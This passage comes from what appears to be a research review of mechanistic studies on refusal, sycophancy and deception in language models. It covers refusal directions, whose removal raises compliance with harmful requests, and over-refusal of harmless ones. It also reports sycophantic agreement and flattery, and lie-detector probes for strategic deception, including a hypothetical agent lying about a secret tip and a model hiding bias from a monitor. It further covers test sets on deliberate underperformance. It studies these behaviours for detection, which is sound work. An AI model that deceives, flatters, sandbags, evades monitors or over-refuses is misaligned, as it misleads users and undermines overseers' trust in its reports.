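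Removing directions revealed larger differences. On prompts covering all 11 kinds of refusal, removing the direction for core safety refusals turned at most 14% of refusals into other replies, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all the kinds did so for 70% to 87%. Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals but left refusal rates of 30% to 50% for several other kinds. The 14% figure seems too low to be consistent with this, but in both results many refusals remain without the safety direction.

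Cosines near 0.5 are weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than they seem. Suppose each of the 11 directions is r + tᵢ, where r is a shared effect of declining and tᵢ reflects the topic of the prompts. If the topic vectors have the same length |t| and are at right angles to r and to each other, the cosine between any two directions is

|r|² / (|r|² + |t|²).

This equals 0.5 when r and the topic vectors are equally long. All 11 directions could then contain the same refusal component. Joad and colleagues found some support for this picture when they analyzed the models' internal features: a core of features was common to all 11 kinds, and many others were specific to a topic or style.

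The same arithmetic applies to over-refusal (declining a harmless request). In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared a direction for refusals of harmful requests with one for over-refusals in Llama-3.1-8B. The cosine reached only 0.41, and they conclude that the two kinds of refusal do not share a direction. But they computed both directions by subtracting the average for answered harmless requests, so in the terms used above, the first is h + r and the second is r. If h and r are at right angles, the cosine between h + r and r is |r| / √(|h|² + |r|²), which is 0.41 when h is about 2.2 times as long as r. The cosine could therefore be this low even if declining had the same effect in both cases.

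Their better evidence is that the over-refusal direction differs between tasks, such as translation and sentiment analysis. We would not expect this with a single vector r, but differences in wording might cause it, since the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets.

Son, Kim and colleagues controlled the wording more carefully in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026). They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on a shared topic. In each set, one prompt asks about something that does not exist, so the model should say it doesn't know, and another makes a similar request about something real but sensitive. Each of these has a harmless, answerable counterpart. Subtracting the counterparts' activations gives one direction for knowledge-based refusal and one for safety-based refusal. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.70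 to 0.79 across six models, measured at the layer where they were most alike.

The high cosine is good evidence for a shared component of declining, because a question about something nonexistent is not usually harmful. But the close matching weakens this inference, because one template asks for a person's phone number, which may look like an invasion of privacy even if the person is fictional. Son and colleagues also report that 92% to 95% of each direction's length lies along the line midway between the two. This share adds no information beyond the cosine, c, because it always equals √((1 + c)/2), which is 71% even for two directions at right angles.

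Their transfer tests suggest the overlap is incomplete. Probes trained on safety-based refusals classified knowledge-based ones with 0.80 to 0.86 accuracy. In the other direction, accuracy was 0.58 to 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Signals specific to one kind of refusal became pronounced only in the final layers. Son and colleagues suggest that a model first commits to declining and then specifies the reason.

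### Several directions for one behavior, and one direction for many languages

More than one direction can control even a single kind of refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by their effect on the output instead of subtracting averages. They found cones in which every direction controls refusal. Each cone consists of all the combinations of a few basic directions with non-negative weights. They also found directions that control refusal independently, meaning that intervening on one does not affect the others.

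The search targeted particular texts, and the model had written the refusals among them under the older, difference-of-averages direction. The result therefore shows several ways to produce the same narrow behavior, rather than a mechanism for each kind of refusal. Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits in GPT-2 are similar.

The best evidence for a single shared direction comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. Removing the English direction raised compliance with harmful requests in all 14 languages, and so did removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel.

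What they share is less clear. Wang, Wang and colleagues dropped harmful prompts with a negative refusal score to ensure that the activations were related to refusal. The score is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the total probability of first tokens such as "Sorry", so it resembles a logit difference between two groups of tokens. This filter removed harmful requests that the model was likely to answer, which are among the cases needed to separate harm (h) from declining (r). In Sarvam-30B, the harm direction alone was nearly the same in every language. The universal direction could therefore reflect harm, declining or both. Repeating the comparison with harmless requests that the model refuses in each language would help to settle this.

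### Whether the 2024 claim was false

Arditi and colleagues' central observation has held up. When Maskey and colleagues repeated the intervention in Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%. The claim of a "single" direction was true of the models Arditi and colleagues studied in the sense that one direction was enough to control most refusals of plainly harmful requests. Wollschläger and colleagues' results contradict the stronger reading, that no other direction can do so. The claim was also too broad if "refusal" includes every kind of declining, because many refusals of incomplete or impossible requests remained when Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction. The original comparison could not show whether the direction represents harm or declining, and Reblitz-Richardson's results suggest that the answer varies between models.

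The refusal direction may also vary with training. Nguyen and colleagues used three methods to train the same three base models to refuse: imitating example replies, imitating replies that include reasoning about safety, and learning to prefer one reply over another. Each method produced a different refusal direction, and in all three models the direction from training with reasoning differed most from the others. The preference method used a somewhat different set of examples, which may explain part of why its direction differed.

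The narrower reading matters to anyone who wants to use the direction. An engineer who read the 2024 result as being about refusal in general might remove the direction to stop a model from declining harmless requests. When Maskey and colleagues tried this, refusals of harmful requests fell more than refusals of harmless ones.

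## Sycophancy: agreement, praise and giving way

Researchers can usually recognize a refusal from the reply alone, but not sycophancy, which depends on how the reply relates to the user's view and to what the model would otherwise have said. If a chat model tells a user that the capital of Australia is Sydney, it may be making a mistake it would make with anyone. The reply is sycophantic only if the model gave it because the user believes it.

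*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) makes the same point in causal terms. Calling an answer sycophantic means claiming that the same model, given the same content, would have answered differently if the user had taken a different stance. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires a cue to the user's view, a shift toward that view, and a loss of accuracy or independent judgment. The last condition can be met even when there is no known right answer. In one example, a user is sure that everyone at a meeting disliked their idea, and the model accepts this more confidently than the evidence allows. In a neutral version of the prompt, the user says only that people were quiet.

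Researchers estimate what the model would otherwise have said by asking it the question neutrally. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as knowing an answer if it gives that answer in at least 80% of 50 samples and assigns it at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely answer. Without such a filter, a model that agrees with the user because it doesn't know the answer would count as sycophantic.

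Definitions of sycophancy also differ on which changes of answer count. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked Gemma-3-4B factual questions and then expressed doubt about its answers. The model abandoned a correct answer on 21% of the questions and replaced a wrong answer with a correct one on 11%. Genadi and colleagues call only the first kind of change sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a revision by the support available at the time rather than by whether the new answer is right. By that standard, both changes are equally unwarranted, because the user gave no reason in either case, and one mechanism may produce both.

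### The main forms

Researchers use the word for at least four behaviors, each of which needs a different comparison.

| Form | Example | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a false claim | The user says 18 − 12 is 5, and the model agrees | The answer when the user gives no view |
| Conforming to an opinion | The user calls modern art the greatest art, and the model adopts the view | The answer to a user with the opposite view |
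| Giving way under pressure | The model answers correctly, the user objects, and the model changes its answer | The first answer |
| Flattery | The model calls a professor brilliant for asking what 18 − 12 is | The praise that the question deserves |

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers, of which 44 covered open agreement with a checkable claim and only 12 covered open praise. Nearly all of the 106 experts they surveyed agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about which behaviors qualify. They broadly accepted selective framing in favor of a user's opinion as sycophantic, but not softened criticism of the user. How models rank also depends on which behavior is tested. Gemini is the most sycophantic model in the SycEval benchmark, which tests whether models give up facts when a user objects, but the least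 sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which tests for validation and indirectness in personal advice.

### When the user is right and when the user is wrong

Agreement with a false claim is the easiest form of sycophancy to divide into cases, because the user's claim and the model's answer can each be right or wrong. For example, the user might state an answer to 18 − 12 before the model gives its own.

| | User says 6 (right) | User says 5 (wrong) |
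|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | "6": genuine agreement | "5": sycophantic agreement |
| Model disagrees | "5": incorrect disagreement | "6": correct disagreement |

Suppose that agreeing shifts the model's average activation by a vector a, that a wrong claim from the user shifts it by w, and that the two together add a further shift s, which occurs only in sycophantic agreement. Comparing agreement with disagreement when the user is wrong gives

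(a + w + s) − w = a + s.

This is mostly a direction for agreeing. If s is zero, adding the direction will still make the model agree with users who are wrong, and a researcher could mistake it for a sycophancy direction. Comparing wrong users with right users when the model agrees gives

(a + w + s) − a = w + s,

which is mostly a direction for falsehood. To isolate s, the researcher also has to compare agreement with disagreement when the user is right, which gives a, and subtract this from the first result. Of these comparisons, only the difference between the two differences tests for something specific to sycophancy.

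Even this test needs another control, because the model's own answer is false in two cells of the table, sycophantic agreement and incorrect disagreement. If giving a false answer shifts the activation by f, the difference between the differences is s + 2f. A researcher can estimate f separately, using false answers to questions on which the user has expressed no view.

### Directions for agreement and praise

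Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise in five chat models from the Qwen3, Llama and GPT-OSS families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used one dataset of 8,000 arithmetic items and eight of about 4,000 statements each, on subjects such as cities and Spanish vocabulary. They independently varied whether the user's claim was right and whether the reply praised the user. The users introduced themselves as professors, so that praise for simple arithmetic would be plainly excessive.

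Vennemeyer and colleagues recorded the activation at the end of each reply. The direction for a behavior was the average activation for that behavior minus the average for all other examples. In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, and after layer 30 the two directions moved somewhat closer again. The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both of the others at every layer. The other four models showed the same pattern. They conclude that early layers represent agreement in general, while later layers separate sycophantic from genuine agreement.

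The late separation does not require anything specific to sycophancy. If the four cells are equally common and s is zero, the direction for sycophantic agreement is proportional to a + g and the one for genuine agreement to a − g, where g = w + f combines the effects of a false claim and a false answer. If a and g are at right angles, the cosine between the two directions is

(|a|² − |g|²) / (|a|² + |g|²).

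This value is close to 1 when g is small and 0 when g and a have the same length. A model that represents agreement early and falsehood later would therefore produce much the same geometry. Computing the difference between the differences would help show whether the model represents anything beyond agreement and falsehood, but Vennemeyer and colleagues did not do this.

They also steered three of the models. The table shows how much steering changed the rate of the target behavior and, after the slash, the rate of whichever of the other two behaviors changed more. Both figures are in percentage points, averaged over layers.

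| Target | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The starting rates make the two agreement rows hard to interpret, even though steering looks highly selective. Before steering, the models agreed with every right claim and almost no wrong ones, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement upward and genuine agreement downward. Steering would also look selective if both behaviors depended on a single direction for agreeing. Adding that direction would increase sycophantic agreement, but genuine agreement could not rise any further. Subtracting it would reduce genuine agreement, but sycophantic agreement could not fall any further. The effects persisted after Vennemeyer and colleagues removed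 the directions for the other two behaviors, but the same ceiling and floor applied.

A harder test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, is more informative because Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies before steering. The effects were much weaker, even at eight times the steering strength. Adding the genuine-agreement direction raised correct agreement from 6.2% to 9.1% but sycophantic agreement by only 0.9 points. A direction for agreeing in general should have raised sycophantic agreement more, since it had plenty of room to rise. Subtracting the sycophantic direction reduced sycophantic agreement by 4.5 points and correct agreement by 0.2. The model therefore seems to treat agreeing with a truth differently from agreeing with a falsehood, though the general signals a and g could be enough to explain the difference.

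In multi-turn conversations, steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model give way 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for steering toward genuine agreement. But the two had similar effects on how often the model reversed itself, adding 0.14 and 0.10 reversals per conversation, respectively.

The evidence that praise is separate is stronger, since neither a nor g has any obvious connection with words such as "brilliant". But it concerns a narrow form of praise, because Vennemeyer and colleagues measured the effect of steering by having the model complete "you are" with an adjective. They also counted all the praise in their data as sycophantic and had no neutral baseline for how much praise the model would otherwise give. Their results show that a model's words of praise can change without its answers changing, but they show less about what leads a model to flatter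 someone.

### Giving way on facts and on opinions

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, July 2026) compared giving way on facts with giving way on opinions in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5-mini wrote the start of each conversation. The user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, and the assistant corrects the claim or takes a neutral position. The user then objects with a stock phrase such as "That's plain wrong", and the model under study replies. GPT-5 labeled the replies, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 88% of the labels.

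Baez and colleagues trained a probe on each form and tested it on both. The table gives AUROC scores.

| Probe trained on | Gemma, facts | Gemma, opinions | Llama, facts | Llama, opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Each probe works nearly as well on the other form in Gemma, but much worse in Llama. Steering gave a similar result. In Gemma, the directions for the two forms had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and steering with either one changed the rate of each form by at least 64 percentage points. In Llama, the cosine similarity was −0.11, and the opinion direction changed the rate of giving way on opinions by 59 points, while the fact direction changed it by only 19. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the two forms in much the same way and Llama represents them more separately.

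The Gemma result may partly reflect shared wording. A classifier that Baez and colleagues trained on only the words of the replies scored 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, almost as high as the probes' scores. Gemma often gives way with a phrase such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", whatever the subject. In Llama, the text classifier scored 0.88 and 0.84, so the activations held somewhat more information than the words.

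The user is always wrong in the factual conversations, so this study compares agreement with disagreement only in the right-hand column of the two-by-two table. Its factual direction is therefore mostly a direction for agreement, and Gemma's overlap could reflect agreement in general. The study also didn't filter for questions the model could answer, and GPT-5-mini wrote the first correction, so a model that gave way may never have known the right answer.

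Baez and colleagues' study supports Vennemeyer and colleagues' main claim that sycophancy is not one thing, at least in Llama. But they found that its structure depends on the model, while Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same structure in every model they tested. Both can be right because the two studies divide the behavior at different points.

### Patching and attention heads

Baez and colleagues build on two earlier studies that treated sycophancy as a single behavior. One of them, *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), compared prompts in which the user states a wrong opinion with prompts in which the user states no opinion. Seven models chose the user's wrong answer to multiple-choice questions 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the preference for the user's answer emerged around layer 19 of 32. Replacing the activation at the last layer with its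 value from a prompt without the opinion reduced sycophancy by 36 points, and the reverse swap induced it. Swapping activations this late is nearly the same as swapping the answers, so these results are weak evidence about where the user's opinion takes effect.

Wang, Li and colleagues also found that wording the opinion as "I believe" instead of "they believe" raised agreement by an average of 13.6 points, but the user's claimed expertise made little difference.

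The other study, by Genadi and colleagues, looked at what happens when a user doubts a correct answer. Probes on the residual stream predicted with up to 99.6% accuracy whether Gemma-3-4B would give way, but steering with them hardly changed how often it did. Steering a small set of attention heads in the middle layers worked better. In Llama-3.2-3B, it reduced the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0%, while steering in random directions reduced it to 42.7%. These heads attend mainly to the user's objection and the model's apology, much like the heads that *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) identified by path patching.

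In some of Genadi and colleagues' examples, the model still apologized after steering but gave the right answer. When asked whether the T-Rex lived closer in time to the Stegosaurus or to humans, the steered model told the user that they were "absolutely correct to question me" and then repeated its correct answer. This reply would count as giving way in a study that labels apologies, but not in one that labels changed answers.

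Genadi and colleagues also compared their directions with earlier truthfulness directions. The average cosine similarity was −0.22, and about a third of the top heads were the same. They conclude that factual accuracy and resistance to pressure depend on related but distinct mechanisms. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, reports much more overlap. Across twelve models, a median of 67% of the heads most important for sycophancy were also among the most important for judging whether a statement is true.

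Much of this difference comes from what each study compared. Genadi and colleagues compared replies that gave way with replies that did not. Pandey compared prompts in which the user was wrong with prompts in which the user was right, and recorded the activations before the model replied. Pandey's comparison varies whether the user's claim is true, so we should expect it to pick out heads that also distinguish true statements from false ones. Pandey also found that a direction for agreeing with opinions was nearly perpendicular to the direction from this comparison, although many of the same heads contributed to both. We should expect this from the two-by-two table too, because the opinion direction comes from comparing agreement with disagreement, not wrong users with right ones.

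Pandey concludes that models register the user's error and agree anyway. The shared heads do affect agreement. Setting them to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed. But in Qwen3-8B, zeroing the corresponding heads lowered agreement by 61 points. The averages behind the direction also include prompts on which the model did not give way, and in Gemma these were the majority. They show that the model usually distinguishes wrong claims from right ones, but not that it does so in the particular cases where it agrees. (What it would mean for a model to believe that the user is wrong is a further question.)

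### A common cause in training

The best argument for treating sycophancy as one behavior is that its forms may share an origin. Shapira and colleagues summarize extensive research that traces sycophancy to training on human approval. People, and the automated models that stand in for human raters, give higher ratings to replies that affirm the user. Training on these ratings rewards agreement even when the user is wrong, and it could also reward flattery, shared opinions and quick apologies. Studies have also had some success steering "sycophancy" as a single behavior. Vennemeyer and colleagues reply that a direction computed from a mixture of behaviors will overlap with the direction for each, so steering along it can shift several at once even if the behaviors are separate.

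Shapira and colleagues think the approval account puts too much weight on the user. They asked four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic questions accompanied by a false claim, and varied the claim's source. Models followed the claim more often when it came from a seemingly credible source than when it came from the user. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. In two smaller models, they then set 1,000 weights to zero, selected using only examples of factual sycophancy. The models deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues therefore see factual sycophancy as a failure of the useful ability to revise an answer in light of new information. They found no consistent evidence that it shares a mechanism with overly positive feedback or the validation of users' moral views.

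The approval account is about why training produced a tendency, not what the model is responding to now, so the private-grader result does not refute it. A model that was rewarded in training for agreeing may still agree when there is nobody to please.

A common cause can also produce separate mechanisms. Training changes each weight according to its effect on the reward. If choosing the user's answer and opening with a compliment both earn higher ratings, training will strengthen whatever produces each, even if the two share no components. Similarly, cold winters can favor both thick fur and body fat in the same animal, but shaving the fur does not remove the fat. On a selected-effects account, agreement and praise might share the function of winning approval but perform it through different mechanisms.

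Approval training may also use existing mechanisms. Pandey found that sycophancy and truth judgments shared heads even in a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B without such training. When Pandey trained Mistral-7B against sycophancy, its sycophancy rate fell from 28% to 2%, but a probe trained on sycophancy prompts still transferred to true and false statements as well as before. Because these measurements rely on the comparison for falsehood, they suggest that training left the model's ability to detect errors in place but changed how the model uses it.

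A researcher could test for a common cause by training copies of one model with and without a reward for approval and checking whether all four forms become more common together. Testing whether they share a mechanism would require intervening on the trained model. Evidence from released models can't easily separate the two questions. OpenAI reported changes to reduce sycophancy when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but Ye and colleagues note that the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT's personal-advice questions. Training may have altered one mechanism and missed another, or it may have weakened a single mechanism without removing it.

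## Deception: falsehood, belief and intent

Recognizing sycophancy requires knowing what the model would otherwise have said, which a researcher can find out by asking again. Deception is harder to recognize because it also depends on what the speaker believes and intends.

### Lying and deceiving

A common definition of lying is stating something one believes to be false. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, trace this definition to the philosopher Don Fallis. Under it, a lie can be a true statement. If someone who thinks a shop is closed tells a rival that it is open, hoping to waste the rival's afternoon, they have lied even if the shop turns out to be open. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) notes that some definitions also require an intention to deceive.

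Deception concerns the listener's beliefs. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses a definition from psychology of deception as a deliberate attempt, "whether successful or not", to give someone a belief that the speaker considers false. In everyday English, "deceive" usually implies success, so a failed attempt would only be attempted deception. Deceiving someone doesn't require a false statement. According to *Truth and Deception* (2026), perjury can depend on whether a statement was literally false, without proof that anyone was misled, while other laws cover statements that mislead by omission or selective emphasis.

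A transcript shows whether a statement is false, if the reader can check it. It shows whether the listener was deceived only if the listener's replies reveal what they came to believe. It rarely shows what the speaker believed or intended, unless the speaker's written reasoning states it. The table applies these distinctions to five cases and counts an attempt to deceive as deception even if it fails.

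| Case | Is the statement false? | Does the speaker believe it is false? | Does the speaker aim to mislead? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error: a model gives an outdated fact | Yes | No | No | Neither |
| Instructed lie: a user tells the model to answer wrongly | Yes | Usually | Not if the listener gave the instruction | A lie if belief is enough, but not deception |
| Role-play: a model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat | Yes | Disputed | Not if the listener knows it is a role | Disputed |
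| Misleading truth: an agent that traded on a secret tip says only that it read public reports, which it did | No | No | Yes | Deception without a lie |
| Strategic lie: the same agent denies having had a tip, to avoid punishment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both |

A researcher who labels replies by falsehood alone will group four of these cases together and miss the misleading truth. For example, *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) uses "lie" for any falsehood and states that the word does not imply intent. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) criticizes earlier honesty tests for often confusing a lack of knowledge with active deception.

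### Faults in existing test sets

The main safety concern is strategic deception, which Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to accomplish some outcome. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

Strategic deception is hard to tell from reflex, a problem biologists also face. A stick insect can't stop looking like a twig. An opossum plays dead only when threatened, but by instinct. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens the door. A poker player's bluff is strategic because it depends on what the opponent will think. One could test whether the dog's behavior is strategic too by seeing whether it keeps whining when its owner is plainly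 skeptical.

The same question arises for a model trained to summarize loan applications. The training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically, which the monitor did not detect. It may have planned to conceal its bias, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, given how narrow the training was, but say that only further experiments could settle the question.

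Role-play causes a second difficulty, because researchers often use fictional scenarios to get models to deceive. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a Secret Service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but surrounded its lines with descriptions of its posture and gaze, as in a short story. MASK would label the reply dishonest, though the model may not have intended to fool anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, but the question itself may have made the scenario seem artificial.

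An early version of a test from *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, has a related problem. The user asks a biology question, says that the right answer will help to build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. A model that wanted to deceive the user would probably not have added the explanation, although Smith and colleagues allow that it may have been unable to hold it back. (Kretschmar and colleagues have since changed the test.)

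Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and it then introduced itself as Qwen. Gemini kept this identity under ordinary questioning, whereas it readily dropped the MASK roles when told to stop role-playing. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt had probably changed the model's belief. If so, its answer was an honest error, although a researcher might have recorded it as a lie.

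### Attributing beliefs and goals to a model

Smith and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. On this view, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. If we know two of three things about an agent (its beliefs, its desires and its actions), we can often work out the third. For example, we know that animals want food and safety, so we can infer what a dog believes about a bowl from how it approaches the bowl.

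This inference is harder with a language model. Nobody knows what goals to attribute to it, if any, and its beliefs can change with the prompt. In a conversation, its only actions are statements, so if it says one thing and later the opposite, there may be no other evidence of which one it believed.

Even good behavioral evidence may not identify one set of beliefs. Smith and colleagues accept that several sets of beliefs can predict the same behavior and that there may be no deeper fact about which is right. As with the gate that computes both AND and OR, looking at the wider system can narrow the options. For example, if a coding agent says a file is missing and then opens it, opening the file is evidence against the agent's statement.

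### Proposed workarounds

One workaround is to detect statements the model believes are false and ignore intent. Such statements are easier to produce than intentional deception, and a strategic liar has to be able to make them. But the researcher still has to establish what the model believes, decide how to treat role-play, and find another way to detect true statements that mislead.

Another approach is to label examples by the model's written reasoning. A model that writes down a plan to deceive is an unusually clear case of deception. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its plan, so a detector could succeed by recognizing text about deceiving. In 2025 the most sophisticated known examples of deception still relied on written reasoning, and Smith and colleagues warned that future models might not need it.

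Researchers can also try to train a known belief into a model, for instance with invented documents that treat it as true. They then have to check whether the model believes it, which is the original problem again. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports evidence that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about.

Studying agents in realistic tasks lets researchers compare actions with words, but it also introduces more alternative explanations for each action. A detector trained on simple lies might happen to work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody can check it without some correctly labeled strategic lies.

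### What must be true inside the model

Correct labels would still not guarantee a working probe, because a probe can generalize only if something inside the model recurs when it deceives. The easiest case would be a single feature active during every deception, whether it helps cause the deception or is only a by-product. Interrogators similarly use stress as a sign of lying, although people can lie without it.

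At the other extreme, Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just an enormous table of stored replies. An observer might call some of the replies deceptive, but nothing in the table would distinguish them from the rest. A more realistic example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to reveal an attack by another, because its search finds that they work. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks even if no part of the program represents the concept. Deception could likewise be a real pattern in a model's behavior without a common internal cause.

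### Sixteen kinds of deceptive instruction

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one probe can detect many kinds of deception. As in Bajwa and Poesio's study, the probe learns to tell whether the same reply followed an honest or a deceptive instruction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced this method.

Natarajan and colleagues took 16 kinds of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, including white lies, evasion, bluffs, concealment, forgery and overt lies. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write an honest and a deceptive instruction for each, along with seven control pairs for behaviors such as joking. Most of their tests used Gemma-2-9B.

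First they trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instruction pair, training facts, tokens and layer. They used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in scores among these choices. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation, the layer for 2.7%, the training facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair's share was 71.0%. These shares depend on the range of options tried, and the Gemma analysis covered only three layers, but the choice of comparison case clearly has a large effect on the scores.

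Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. Probes that detected the wording of the instructions should produce the same result.

They then applied the probes to ten existing test sets. The table gives AUROC scores for the default pair ("Pretend you are an honest person…" or "a deceptive person…") and for the best of the 16 specific pairs on each set.

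| Test set | Default pair | Best specific pair |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game (*Liars' Bench*) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Underperforming on purpose | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

A single pair chosen in advance averaged 0.721. The 0.797 is inflated because the researchers chose each winner using the same examples they scored it on. When they chose the winner on half of a test set, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so some of the advantage is real.

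Smith and colleagues modeled their Gemini and Qwen experiment on the Convincing Game, and found that such a prompt may change a model's belief. So the near-perfect score on the Convincing Game doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct.

### Specific signals and a shared one

In a further test, Natarajan and colleagues created examples of each of the 16 kinds. For eight of the kinds, the matching probe ranked in the top three on those examples. Random rankings would give about three, so the probes seem to detect something specific to their kind. But many probes scored well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which suggests that they also detect a shared signal.

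Both can be true of the same model. Suppose that, like the kinds of refusal, each kind of deception i shifts the activations by a shared part plus a specific one, s + tᵢ. If s and all the tᵢ are equally long and at right angles, a probe along s + tᵢ separates honest from deceptive examples of its own kind by twice as much as it does for any other kind. When the two groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread,

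AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where d is the separation in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d is 4.2 for the matching probe and 2.1 for the others, their scores are 0.999 and 0.93. Every probe then detects the deception, and the matching one still ranks first. If the signals are weaker and d is 1.0 and 0.5, the scores are 0.76 and 0.64, and the choice of probe matters more.

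However, the specific signals may not correspond to kinds of deception. The new examples came from prompts that told the model to deceive in a particular way, so a matching probe may have detected a paraphrase of its own training instruction. When Natarajan and colleagues grouped the probes by how similarly they scored the ten test sets, the forgery probe was grouped with those for white lies and evasion, while the counterfeit probe was in a group by itself. If the groups reflected kinds of deception, the forgery and counterfeit probes should have been together, because the forgery instruction was to fabricate details or evidence and the counterfeit instruction was to make up sources or evidence.

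### Detecting the instruction instead of the lie

A probe trained on instructed lies can succeed without detecting lies. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave a model honest and deceptive instructions and then inserted replies that gave no answer. A probe still distinguished the two instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.989. On new games and new wordings it scored between 0.66 and 0.95. Since none of the replies was false, the probe can only have detected the instruction or its effects on the model.

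When a model writes its own answers, "instructed to lie" and "lied" can still be nearly the same label. If the two instructions are equally common, the labels agree on a share

γ = ½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

of the examples, where d_h is how often the model lies under the honest instruction and d_d is how often it lies under the deceptive one. A perfectly obedient model gives γ = 1, and no test on its answers can tell the labels apart. In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so γ was about 0.785. Only the remaining fifth or so of the examples can reveal which label a probe follows.

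Jayabahu also tested whether such probes could separate lies from truthful answers given under the same kind of deceptive instruction. Only two of the five wordings produced enough lies and truthful answers to compare, and the probes scored 0.607 and 0.080 on them.

A probe's success on new subjects doesn't rule out this shortcut. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies shared a prompt template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

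Von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, the true answers followed the assistant's prompt and the false ones followed the character's, so the prompt alone revealed which answers were true. The researchers then removed this clue by placing both answers after the character's prompt. The table shows AUROC scores for Llama-3.3-70B.

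| What the probe learned to separate | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after instructed lies and honest replies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
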